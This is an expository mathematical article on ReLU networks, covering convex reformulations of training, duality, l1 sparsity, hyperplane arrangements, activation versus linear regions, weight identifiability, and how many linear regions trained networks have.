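# Convex analysis and polytope structure in trained neural networks

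## ReLU networks, convex problems and polytopes

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the function fits a collection of examples. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey by Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the most common building block. The ReLU is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions and its output follows a single linear formula inside each one.

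Convex analysis studies sets without dents and functions whose graphs never bend downward. It applies to ReLU networks in two ways. First, the inputs that activate the same neurons form a convex set, so the geometry of convex bodies applies to that set. Second, for some architectures, the non-convex training problem has the same optimal value as a convex problem whose solution can be converted into an optimal network.

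### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. With the ReLU activation, its output is max(0, w·x + b), where w is the list of weights and b is the bias. The neuron is on where w·x + b is positive and off elsewhere. A layer is a set of neurons that read the same input, and its width is the number of neurons in it. A network gets its depth from stacking layers, each of which reads the outputs of the one before. All layers except the last are called hidden layers, and the last usually computes only a weighted sum.

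A network with one hidden layer of m neurons computes

f(x) = α₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + αₘ max(0, wₘ·x + bₘ).

Zeger and Pilanci (2026), in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, count the output layer and call this a two-layer network. Other authors count only the hidden layers, which is worth remembering when comparing theorems. Without the ReLUs depth would gain nothing, because a linear function of a linear function is again linear. ("Linear" here covers any formula Ax + c; with the constant c a mathematician would say "affine".)

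A small case shows where the pieces come from. Take one input and two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1).

The function f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) is a network with two ReLU neurons. Below x = 0 both neurons are off and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is on, so f(x) = x. Above 1 both are on and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph therefore has three straight pieces and two kinks, one for each neuron. In general, a neuron that contributes α max(0, wx + b) adds a kink at x = −b/w and changes the slope there by α|w|. With enough neurons, one hidden layer can therefore reproduce any continuous graph that consists of finitely many straight pieces.

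Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the targets, often by the squared error. Weight decay adds a charge for large weights, and the quantity to minimise becomes

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (β/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where β sets the strength of the charge. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers this total. The stochastic version estimates the direction from a few examples at a time.

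### Convex problems, and why training is not one

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex and a crescent is not. A function f is convex if

f(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≤ θf(x) + (1 − θ)f(y)

for all points x and y and every θ between 0 and 1. In a drawing, the chord between two points of the graph never dips below the graph. The three-piece function above fails this test, since it is 0 at x = 0 and at x = 2 but 1 halfway between. A convex problem asks for the smallest value of a convex function over a convex set. Ordinary least-squares fitting is an example.

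Every local minimum of such a problem is also a global minimum, and Boyd and Vandenberghe give a short proof in *Convex Optimization*. Suppose x is a local minimum, meaning that no allowed point close to x has a lower value, but some distant allowed point y does. The point a fraction θ of the way from x to y is also allowed, because the set is convex. Since the function f is convex, its value at that point is at most θf(y) + (1 − θ)f(x), which is below f(x) for every θ above zero, however small. There are then better points arbitrarily close to x, which contradicts the assumption that x is a local minimum. An algorithm that only moves downhill has therefore found the best possible value if it reaches a local minimum.

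Network training carries no such guarantee. Zeger and Pilanci attribute this to the product of inner and outer weights, and the problem already appears with one neuron and one training example. If the input and target are both 1 and there is no bias or weight decay, the loss is ½(α max(0, w) − 1)². The settings w = 2, α = ½ and w = ½, α = 2 both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at w = α = 1.25, the output is about 1.56 and the loss about 0.16, so the loss is not convex. At w = −1, the neuron is off and the output is 0 for any α. A small change to either weight leaves the loss at ½, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

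Even from sensible starting weights, training can get stuck in subtler ways than through a dead neuron. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied sums of k ReLUs without outer weights. They drew the inputs from a standard Gaussian and took the targets from another network of the same form with orthonormal weight vectors, so a perfect fit existed. Their computer-assisted proof shows that bad local minima exist for k from 6 to 20, in arbitrarily large input dimension, and training often ran into them in their experiments. Since these networks have no outer weights, a ReLU inside a squared error is enough to create bad local minima, even without a product of weights.

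In the same paper, however, giving the trained network slightly more neurons than the target appeared to reduce the bad minima drastically. Huchette and colleagues also note that, in practice, networks trained by well-tuned stochastic gradient descent tend to do well on new examples, even though the method is not generally guaranteed to reach a global optimum. A convex reformulation is therefore useful less for rescuing failed training runs than for providing an optimum that researchers can identify and study.

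### Lower bounds from the dual problem

Duality helps us judge how good a solution to an optimisation problem is. Suppose the problem is to minimise f₀(x) subject to constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, 2, …. We give each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and define g(λ) as the minimum of f₀(x) + λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + … over all x, whether or not x satisfies the constraints. At any x that does satisfy them, the added terms are zero or negative, so g(λ) ≤ f₀(x). Every choice of multipliers therefore gives a lower bound on the true minimum. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest bound.

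The minimum of x² subject to x ≥ 1 is 1. In standard form the constraint is 1 − x ≤ 0. With multiplier λ, the Lagrangian x² + λ(1 − x) is smallest at x = λ/2, which gives the lower bound g(λ) = λ − λ²/4. This bound is ¾ at λ = 1 and reaches the exact minimum, 1, at λ = 2.

The difference between the true minimum and the best bound is the duality gap. Boyd and Vandenberghe stress that the bound holds for every problem, convex or not, and that the dual is always convex. For convex problems the gap is usually zero, and it is guaranteed to be zero if some point satisfies every inequality constraint strictly. Non-convex problems can have a positive gap. For example, if x can only be 0 or 2 and we minimise −x subject to x ≤ 1, only x = 0 qualifies, so the minimum is 0, but the best bound, at λ = 1, is −1. The dual in effect replaces the two allowed values with the whole segment from 0 to 2, where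 the minimum under the same constraint is −1.

This filling-in makes duality useful for networks. Taking the dual of a training problem twice produces a convex problem whose minimum is at most that of the original. The convex problem solves the original when the gap between the two minima is zero, which Zeger and Pilanci report is the case for two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay and enough neurons.

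### Why an l1 penalty produces zeros

The convex problems this procedure produces are related to the Lasso, a method for fitting linear models that Robert Tibshirani introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). The Lasso's penalised form minimises the squared error plus β times the l1 norm of the coefficients, which is the sum of their absolute values. The solutions are sparse, meaning that many coefficients are exactly zero. In Tibshirani's prostate cancer example, the Lasso kept three of eight clinical measures.

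A penalty on squares behaves differently, and a single coefficient μ is enough to show why. Ryan Tibshirani, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, compares two problems in which Y is the observed value:

- Minimising ½(Y − μ)² + λ|μ| gives μ = 0 whenever |Y| ≤ λ, and otherwise moves Y towards zero by λ.
- Minimising ½(Y − μ)² + λμ² gives μ = Y/(1 + 2λ), which is zero only if Y is.

With Y = 0.8 and λ = 1, the absolute-value penalty gives a coefficient of 0 and the squared penalty gives about 0.27. The absolute-value penalty has the same slope at any distance from zero, so when the signal is weak, shrinking the coefficient all the way to zero lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. The slope of the squared penalty approaches zero as the coefficient does, so the coefficient shrinks but stays nonzero.

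When there are two coefficients and the penalty has a fixed limit, the pairs allowed under the l1 norm fill a square with its corners on the axes, while those allowed under the squared penalty fill a disc. The curves of equal error are ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the best allowed pair is where a growing ellipse first touches the shape. It often touches the square at a corner, where one coefficient is zero, but the disc has no corners. Among penalties based on powers of the coefficients, sparsity requires a power of at most 1 and convexity requires a power of at least 1, so only the l1 norm has both properties.

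The group Lasso applies the idea to blocks of coefficients. It penalizes the unsquared length of each block, and so sets whole blocks to zero. In the convex version of network training, each block is the linear model for one pattern of a neuron being on or off across the training data. Weight decay produces sparsity in a ReLU network, even though a sum of squares ordinarily does not. Scaling a neuron's inner weights w up and its outer weight α down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, and at the scaling that minimizes the squared penalty, the penalty equals β times the length of w times |α|. This is β times the unsquared length of the vector αw, the same form as the group Lasso penalty.

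### Half-spaces, polyhedra and arrangements

A hyperplane is the set of points x with a·x = b for some nonzero vector a and number b. In two dimensions it is a line, and in three it is a plane. The points on one side of it, a·x ≤ b, form a half-space. A polyhedron is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces. Strictly, a polytope is a bounded polyhedron, but machine-learning authors often call both polytopes. A finite set of hyperplanes is a hyperplane arrangement, and its regions are the connected pieces of space left after removing the hyperplanes.

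Three lines in a plane, no two parallel and not all through one point, divide it into seven regions. The first line makes two regions, and the second crosses it to make four. The third line crosses both of the others, which divide it into three parts, and each part splits an existing region in two. The only bounded region is the triangle in the middle. Three of the others lie across its sides and three beyond its corners. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Basic definitions, the intersection poset and the characteristic polynomial* extends the argument to m lines in general position, which make m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1 regions.

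Each neuron in a first hidden layer contributes one such line, the set where w·x + b = 0. Huchette and colleagues work through a layer with two inputs, here u and v, and three neurons that apply the ReLU to these totals:

- 2.3u − 1.9v + 0.6
- −0.9u − 0.7v + 4.8
- 3v − 5

Three neurons have eight possible combinations of on and off, but the lines make only seven regions. All three neurons are on inside the triangle, and no region has all three off. If an output layer adds the three neurons' outputs, the network computes 1.4u + 0.4v + 0.4 inside the triangle. Across the side where the second neuron in the list switches off, it computes 2.3u + 1.1v − 4.4. The two formulas agree on the line between these regions, so the output does not jump there.

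One hidden layer can match any piecewise linear function of a single input. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out that this fails with more inputs, even if the layer's lines are in the right places. For example, the function that equals the smaller of u and v when both are positive, and zero otherwise, has a crease along the diagonal u = v only where both inputs are positive. A neuron in a single hidden layer changes the slope by the same amount along its whole line, so making a crease that stops partway requires a second hidden layer.

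### Three objects that share a name

The literature on ReLU networks uses "polytope" for things that live in different spaces:

- Regions of input space are sets of inputs, with the network's neurons as their boundaries.
- Chambers of weight space are sets of weight vectors for one neuron, with the training points as their boundaries.
- Slope polytopes have as corners the slopes of the linear pieces of a convex function.

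The equation w·x = 0 defines the boundaries of both input regions and weight chambers. For a fixed weight vector w, the solutions are the inputs at which the neuron switches on or off. For a fixed training example x, they are the weight vectors at which the neuron switches on or off for that example. Input regions therefore describe a network after training, while chambers depend only on the data and exist before training.

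Slope polytopes rely on the fact that the maximum of several linear functions is always convex. For example, |x| is the maximum of x and −x. Its slopes are 1 and −1, and its slope polytope is the segment between them. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes the general correspondence, in which convex piecewise linear functions arise as support functions of polytopes. The support function of a polytope takes a direction x and returns the largest value of y·x over all points y in the polytope.

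### Whether the pieces explain the network

A ReLU network is exactly linear on each of its pieces, but sources differ in how confident they are that knowing the pieces can show what the network has learned. *Neural network polytopes (Colab notebook)*, a forum post, calls the piecewise view the "polytope theory" of neural networks and suggests it as a potential approach to interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what a trained network does. Huchette and colleagues also think it may be possible to interpret a network through what happens in each piece, but add that researchers have only begun to answer the questions this raises. Zeger and Pilanci are more confident, calling the two-layer network interpretable because its convex form is a sparse mixture of linear models, each tuned to its own part of the data.

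The formula inside a region is attractive because it is exact and people know how to read a linear model. But it holds only inside that region. In the three-neuron example, the coefficient of u is 1.4 on one side of a line and 2.3 on the other. The number of regions can also grow exponentially with depth, so Huchette and colleagues call direct inspection of every region prohibitive. The coefficients can also be hard to interpret, because a local formula for a network that classifies photographs has one coefficient per pixel and doesn't directly refer to objects such as cats.

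A complete list of regions and their formulas would be enough to compute every output of the network, but a reader could still have no idea what the network had learned. The list helps only if a small number of regions account for the network's behaviour on real data, or if neighbouring regions have enough in common that a person can describe many of them at once.

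## How activation patterns divide the input space into linear regions

A ReLU neuron passes on its total input unchanged when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. Both operations are linear, so once we know which neurons are on for an input, the rest of the computation is linear algebra. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off, and an activation region is the set of inputs that share a pattern.

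### From a pattern to a formula

Suppose layer k of the network has a weight matrix Wₖ, with one row per neuron, and a list of biases bₖ. Write zₖ for the totals that its neurons compute before applying the ReLU, so that z₁ = W₁x + b₁. For a fixed pattern, let Sₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of the layer that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. The layer's output is then Sₖzₖ, and the next layer computes

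zₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Sₖzₖ + bₖ₊₁.

Substituting one layer into the next shows that every total is a linear formula in the original input, zₖ = Pₖx + qₖ. The recursion starts from P₁ = W₁ and q₁ = b₁ and continues with

Pₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁SₖPₖ and qₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Sₖqₖ + bₖ₊₁.

The output layer has no ReLU, so its P and q are the A and c of the local linear model f(x) = Ax + c. With two hidden layers,

A = W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁ and c = W₃S₂W₂S₁b₁ + W₃S₂b₂ + b₃.

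The same recursion gives the region in which this formula holds. A hidden neuron with total p·x + q is on where this total is positive and off where it is negative. Each neuron therefore contributes one inequality, s(p·x + q) ≥ 0, where s = 1 if the neuron is on and s = −1 if it is off. The inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities form the activation region together with its boundary. This set is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron.

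In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) compute a region's inequalities layer by layer. Many are redundant because the others already imply them. To find the ones that form sides of the region, Gaines and Bi loosen each inequality slightly in turn and run a linear program to look for a point that violates the original inequality but satisfies all the others. If such a point exists, flipping the corresponding neuron gives the activation pattern of a neighbouring region. Repeating this from each new region eventually lists them all, though most networks have too many regions to finish the list.

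Finding the local model at a single input x takes much less work. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that the derivatives and output at x determine this model, where A is the matrix of derivatives and c = f(x) − Ax. Standard software computes these derivatives automatically.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) also carries out the derivation for any activation function made of straight pieces, not just the ReLU. The diagonal matrix then holds the slope of the piece each neuron is using, and that piece's intercept contributes to the constant term. For a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, the zeros in Sₖ become 0.01.

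### A network with seven activation regions and five linear regions

Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)).

Neurons 1 and 2 apply the ReLU to x₁ and x₂. Neuron 3 subtracts their outputs from 1 and applies the ReLU again, and its output is the network's output.

At the input (0.5, 0.25), neurons 1 and 2 are on, and neuron 3 is also on because its total is 0.25. All the diagonal entries are therefore 1, and multiplying out gives A = (−1, −1) and c = 1. The local model is 1 − x₁ − x₂, which holds wherever x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. At (0.5, −3), neuron 2 is off, so its diagonal entry is 0. This removes x₂ from the calculation and leaves A = (−1, 0), c = 1 and an output of 0.5. The local model here is 1 − x₁, which holds for x₁ between 0 and 1 and any x₂ below 0.

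Three neurons have eight possible patterns, and seven of them occur:

| Neurons that are on | Inputs | Formula for f |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| 1 and 3 | 0 < x₁ < 1, x₂ < 0 | 1 − x₁ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ < 0, 0 < x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₂ |
| 3 | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 0 |
| 1 | x₁ > 1, x₂ < 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 1 | 0 |

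The missing pattern, with all three neurons off, cannot occur because neuron 3's total is 1 whenever neurons 1 and 2 are off. The region where all three are on is a triangle, and the other six regions extend to infinity.

A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear formula. The three activation regions where neuron 3 is off touch one another and all have the formula f = 0, so they form a single linear region. The network therefore has seven activation regions but only five linear regions. The region where f = 0 is not convex, because it contains the points (1.5, −1) and (−1, 1.5) but not their midpoint, (0.25, 0.25), where the output is 0.5.

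In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) say that much of the literature conflates activation regions with linear regions. They prove that activation regions are always convex, and that each linear region is a union of activation regions once boundary points are included, so there are never more linear regions than activation regions.

### Bent hyperplanes

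The boundaries of neurons 1 and 2 are the straight lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Neuron 3 switches where max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) = 1, and this boundary has two corners. It follows the vertical line x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative. At (1, 0) neuron 2 switches on, and the boundary bends to follow the diagonal to (0, 1), where neuron 1 switches off and the boundary continues left along x₂ = 1.

The usual name for such a boundary is a bent hyperplane. Within one activation region of the earlier layers, a neuron's total is a single linear formula, so the set where it equals zero is flat. When the boundary crosses into another region the formula changes, and the boundary changes direction. Hanin and Rolnick show that, apart from a set of weights with measure zero, a bent hyperplane can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. (A set of measure zero is one that random weights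 drawn from a continuous distribution have no chance of hitting.)

The word "hyperplane" can be misleading here, because these boundaries can be closed or consist of separate pieces. Suppose the first layer also has neurons for max(0, −x₁) and max(0, −x₂), and neuron 3 subtracts all four outputs from 1. Its total is then 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, and its boundary is a diamond around the origin. If it subtracts only the two outputs that depend on x₁, its total is 1 − |x₁| and its boundary is the two lines x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. Gaines and Bi draw an example in which three first-layer lines make seven regions, and a second-layer neuron adds a ring of six segments around the central triangle. The ring cuts each of the six outer regions in two, making thirteen regions in all. A neuron with a closed boundary can respond only to inputs inside a bounded patch, which no first-layer neuron can do.

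The average region has few sides, however complicated the bending. Gaines and Bi prove that in a fully connected network with d inputs, regions have at most 2d neighbours on average for any width and depth, again except for a measure-zero set of weights. The seven-region example has nine pieces of boundary, each between two regions, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6, which is below the limit of 4.

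### When neighbouring regions share a formula

The merger in the example would still occur after a small change to every weight and bias. At x₂ = 2, moving from positive to negative x₁ switches neuron 1 off, but neuron 1 can affect the output only through neuron 3, which is off on both sides. Neuron 3 would stay off near (0, 2) after the change, so the output there would still be constant. In general, a neuron has no effect on the slope at an input if every path from it to the output goes through a neuron that is off.

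Some other mergers happen only because the weights take particular values. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so its two activation regions form one linear region. Changing the first outer weight from 1 to 1.01 makes the slope 1.01 for x > 0 and leaves it at 1 for x < 0, so there are two linear regions again.

All weights sufficiently similar to those of the seven-region network also produce a merger, and these weights do not have measure zero. The network is therefore a counterexample to the common assumption that all mergers are accidental. Patel and Montúfar (2025) make this assumption in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, where they suppose that two activation regions whose patterns differ in one neuron never have the same slope, and describe this as true for all weights outside a set of measure zero. Activation regions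 and linear regions would then coincide.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, give the correct condition for neighbouring activation regions to share a formula. For generic weights, meaning all weights outside a certain measure-zero set, this happens exactly where some whole layer is off. The output is constant near such a place because no signal passes through that layer. So for generic weights, the network is constant on any linear region that joins several activation regions.

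Layer width mostly determines how much this matters. One active neuron is enough to keep a layer from being off, so such a merger is probably rare in a network whose layers are all wide, and more of a concern if one layer is narrow. Hanin and Rolnick conclude that the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are generically very similar. The assumption is also less of a problem for Patel and Montúfar's own measure, the density of region boundaries near the data, because their formula counts a neuron at an input only if a path of active neurons leads from it to the output, which excludes the invisible boundaries.

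### What changes at a boundary

Crossing a boundary at a typical point switches one neuron and leaves the others as they were. Grillo and Montúfar work out what this does to A. Let p·x + q be the neuron's total near the crossing, and let g be the column of numbers that says how much each output of the network changes per unit of the neuron's output. Then

A(on) − A(off) = gp,

where p is a row, so the product is a matrix. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of p, which means that its rank is at most one. The constant changes by gq, so the two formulas differ by g(p·x + q), which is zero on the boundary itself.

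Moving from (0.5, 0.25) to (0.5, −3) in the example crosses only the line x₂ = 0. There p = (0, 1) and g = −1, so switching neuron 2 off changes A from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0). With a single output, A is one row, so any change to it has rank at most one. The result becomes informative with many outputs. If a network sorts 784-pixel images into ten classes, A has 7,840 entries, but the 784 numbers in p and the ten in g determine its change at a boundary.

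This property makes precise how neighbouring regions are alike, and it holds for any continuous piecewise linear function, because two formulas that agree along a shared flat side can differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. With only one hidden layer, p and g are the same at every crossing of a neuron's boundary, but with more layers they depend on which other neurons are on. For example, switching neuron 3 on adds (−1, 0) to A across the vertical part of its boundary and (−1, −1) across the diagonal part.

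### Whether the partition belongs to the function or to the weights

The linear regions depend only on the function f, but the activation regions can also depend on the weights that compute it. For instance, if the bias of neuron 3 is −1 instead of 1, neuron 3 is never on and the output is 0 everywhere. We can then move the lines of neurons 1 and 2 anywhere, which changes the activation regions without changing the function.

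Two kinds of change to the weights leave both the network's function and its activation regions unchanged. Reordering the neurons of a layer only relabels them. The rescaling from the weight-decay argument, applied to the bias as well as the incoming weights, never changes the sign of a neuron's total, so no boundary moves. It matters whether a function determines the weights apart from these two symmetries, because it would then determine the activation regions too.

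*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows that a network's weights can often be recovered from its outputs alone. Along any line through input space, the output consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. The method locates these kinks, searches along short lines around each one for other points on the same boundary, and fits a hyperplane to the points by regression. If the function has kinks along the entire hyperplane, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron, and its equation gives that neuron's weights and bias up to scale and sign. For later neurons, the method uses the angles at which their boundaries bend to work out the ratios of their weights. For example, the diagonal part of neuron 3's boundary runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because neurons 1 and 2 feed into it with equal weights. If the weight from neuron 2 were −2 instead of −1, the diagonal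 would end at (0, 0.5).

Their theorem excludes a measure-zero set of networks and has two main conditions. Every activation region must be a separate linear region, and the boundaries of any two connected neurons must cross. The seven-region network fails the first condition. Its function has no crease along x₂ = 0 where x₁ is greater than 1, so a test that requires a complete line would reject neuron 2 as a first-layer neuron. Grillo and Montúfar show that, for generic weights, the order of the layers can still be determined from the function. Three creases meet at (1, 0), and the one that doesn't border a region of constant output belongs to the earlier layer.

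In Rolnick and Körding's experiments, the method almost exactly recovered the first layer of small networks with two, three or four layers, including networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. It also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. The networks were fully connected, with layers of modest width. Rolnick and Körding expect the algorithm to fail if the network has pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values in an image network, or if noise is added to the outputs.

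Even complete knowledge of the boundaries can leave a question open, because a boundary doesn't show which side is on. Compare

max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

with

max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, the difference between the two networks' outputs is x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0. The networks therefore compute the same function and have the same three boundaries, but every neuron that is on in one is off in the other. The functions are equal only because the weights cancel exactly, and Grillo and Montúfar exclude such cancellations by assuming generic weights.

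Other ambiguities survive small changes to the weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which weights can vary without affecting the function, beyond reordering and rescaling:

- A neuron may be off for every input, like neuron 3 with a bias of −1.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be on together, so the weight between them never has any effect.
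- A later layer may output zero wherever some detail of the earlier layers would have shown.
- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat set of lower dimension, which lets a neuron in the next layer tilt its hyperplane around that set without changing its response.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of starting weights for each of several architectures. They measured the functional dimension, the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. A value below the maximum suggests a hidden symmetry. With inputs and layers of width 15, 66% of networks with three hidden layers reached the maximum, but only 5% of those with five hidden layers did. At width 5, the shares were 25% and 1%. The method can underestimate the dimension, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were also small and untrained.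 Still, the shares drop so steeply with depth that uniqueness seems a poor default assumption for deep networks.

Theoretical results are more favourable, but they show that weights without hidden symmetries exist, not how likely a network is to have them. Grigsby and colleagues proved that such weights exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar extend this to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. They also construct networks that have hidden symmetries even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function, so pruning spare neurons doesn't always leave a unique description. Activation patterns therefore depend partly on the particular weights that training found, and differences between patterns may not reflect differences in the function.

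### Smooth activations

Many language models use smooth activation functions, whose graphs have no exactly straight pieces, instead of the ReLU. One way to extend the idea of linear regions to these models starts from an account by Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, which Gaines and Bi include in their review of the field. It treats a ReLU network as built from max-affine splines, functions that take the largest value among several linear formulas at each input. For a single ReLU with input t, the formulas are 0 and t, and the neuron's state indicates which is larger.

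The ReLU outputs the larger of t and 0, while a smooth activation can output a weighted average of them. Giving t the weight 1/(1 + e^(−kt)) and 0 the remaining weight produces t/(1 + e^(−kt)), an activation function known as Swish. The weight on t plays the role of the 0 or 1 in the diagonal matrix, but it varies continuously with the input. It is close to 0 or 1 when t is far from 0, and the function approaches the ReLU as k grows. The sharp boundaries between regions become gradual transitions.

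With k = 10 in all three neurons of the example, the output at (0.5, 0.25) is 0.256 instead of 0.25. The slopes are about −1.12 and −1.20, compared with −1 and −1 in the ReLU network, so the local model changes much more than the output. At (0.5, −3), where the totals of neurons 2 and 3 are further from zero, the slopes are about −1.05 and 0, closer to the ReLU network's slopes of −1 and 0.

Gaines and Bi say that their results could extend to other piecewise linear activations but have no immediate implications for smooth ones. A smooth network still has a best linear approximation at every input, but no inequalities mark where that approximation stops holding, so how far from the input it can be used depends on how much error is acceptable.

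## How many regions trained networks have and how training moves them

Researchers have long used the number of regions to measure how complicated a network's function can be. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) traces this use to 2014 and finds six different definitions of a region in the literature. One of its example networks, with two inputs and six neurons, has from three to seven regions depending on the definition. Hanin and Rolnick count activation regions with nonzero volume, as do Gaines and Bi, so we can compare their numbers directly.

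### The count for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer of m neurons and d inputs, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The formula requires the neurons' hyperplanes to be in general position, which weights drawn at random satisfy with probability 1. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as before. Eight neurons with four inputs give 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163.

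The argument for lines also works in any dimension. When we add a hyperplane, the existing ones cut it into pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, so the formula for d − 1 gives the number of pieces. In the example, seven hyperplanes in four dimensions make 99 regions. They cut the eighth hyperplane into 64 pieces, so adding it gives 99 + 64 = 163 regions.

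*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) credits the formula to Zaslavsky and notes that it gives the maximum, since hyperplanes in special positions make fewer regions. Gaines and Bi trained networks with one layer of eight neurons on four-dimensional data, listed every region, and found 163 each time. Training had moved and tilted the hyperplanes without changing the total. The number of regions in a network with one hidden layer therefore does not indicate what the network has learned.

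### How depth can multiply regions

A second layer can create more regions because the first may map several inputs to the same output. Montúfar and colleagues compare this to folding a sheet of paper. The function |x| folds the line at zero, so a later layer that bends the output at x = 3 also bends it at x = −3. Each further fold doubles the number of copies.

Two neurons are enough to fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half:

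t(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2).

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. If two more neurons apply the same formula to the result, the output rises and falls twice and has four straight pieces. L such layers produce 2ᴸ pieces between 0 and 1. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21 on the whole line.

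The construction by Montúfar and colleagues does this for every input coordinate at once. In a layer of n neurons, each of the d coordinates gets p = n/d neurons, rounded down, which fold p strips of that coordinate onto one another. Together, these folds map pᵈ boxes of the input space onto one another, so any pattern that later layers produce on one box appears on all of them. With four inputs and 16 neurons per layer, each folding layer multiplies the number of regions by 4⁴ = 256. The regions also remain when the weights change slightly, so random weights have a nonzero chance of producing at least this many, though Montúfar and colleagues add that the chance may be very small.

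### How many regions networks have in practice

Hanin and Rolnick explained in 2019 why the number of regions is small. In a network with one input, a neuron that contributes many boundaries must have a total that crosses zero many times. The tent-shaped function achieves this because its slopes double at every layer and its biases put each crossing in the middle of a swing. With random starting weights of the usual size, the slopes stay moderate in every layer and the biases don't center the crossings, so a neuron deep in the network adds about as many boundaries as one in the first layer.

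Their theorem turns this into a bound. In a sufficiently large cube of input space, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)ᵈ / d!,

where N is the number of neurons and is at least d. The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' totals are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula, although it could enter through T if slopes grew from layer to layer. The same thing could happen during training, and the theorem does not rule it out.

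Hanin and Rolnick therefore also counted regions during training. For networks learning MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, dipped slightly, and recovered over 20 passes through the data. They then trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task where having many regions should help. The predicted starting count was 96²/2 = 4,608. The count rose as the network memorised more points, but only by a small factor.

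If depth hardly matters, a deep network should have about as many regions as a single layer with the same total number of neurons. We can check this against the complete counts that Gaines and Bi published in 2026. Their networks had four inputs and learned to separate three clusters of points, with five runs for each architecture. The last two columns of the table come from the formula for one layer and from the folding construction.

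| Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Regions after training | One layer with as many neurons | Folding construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,000 ± 9,000 | 41,449 | 644,352 |
| 3 | 223,000 ± 72,000 | 213,053 | 165 million |
| 4 | 624,000 ± 96,000 | 679,121 | 42 billion |

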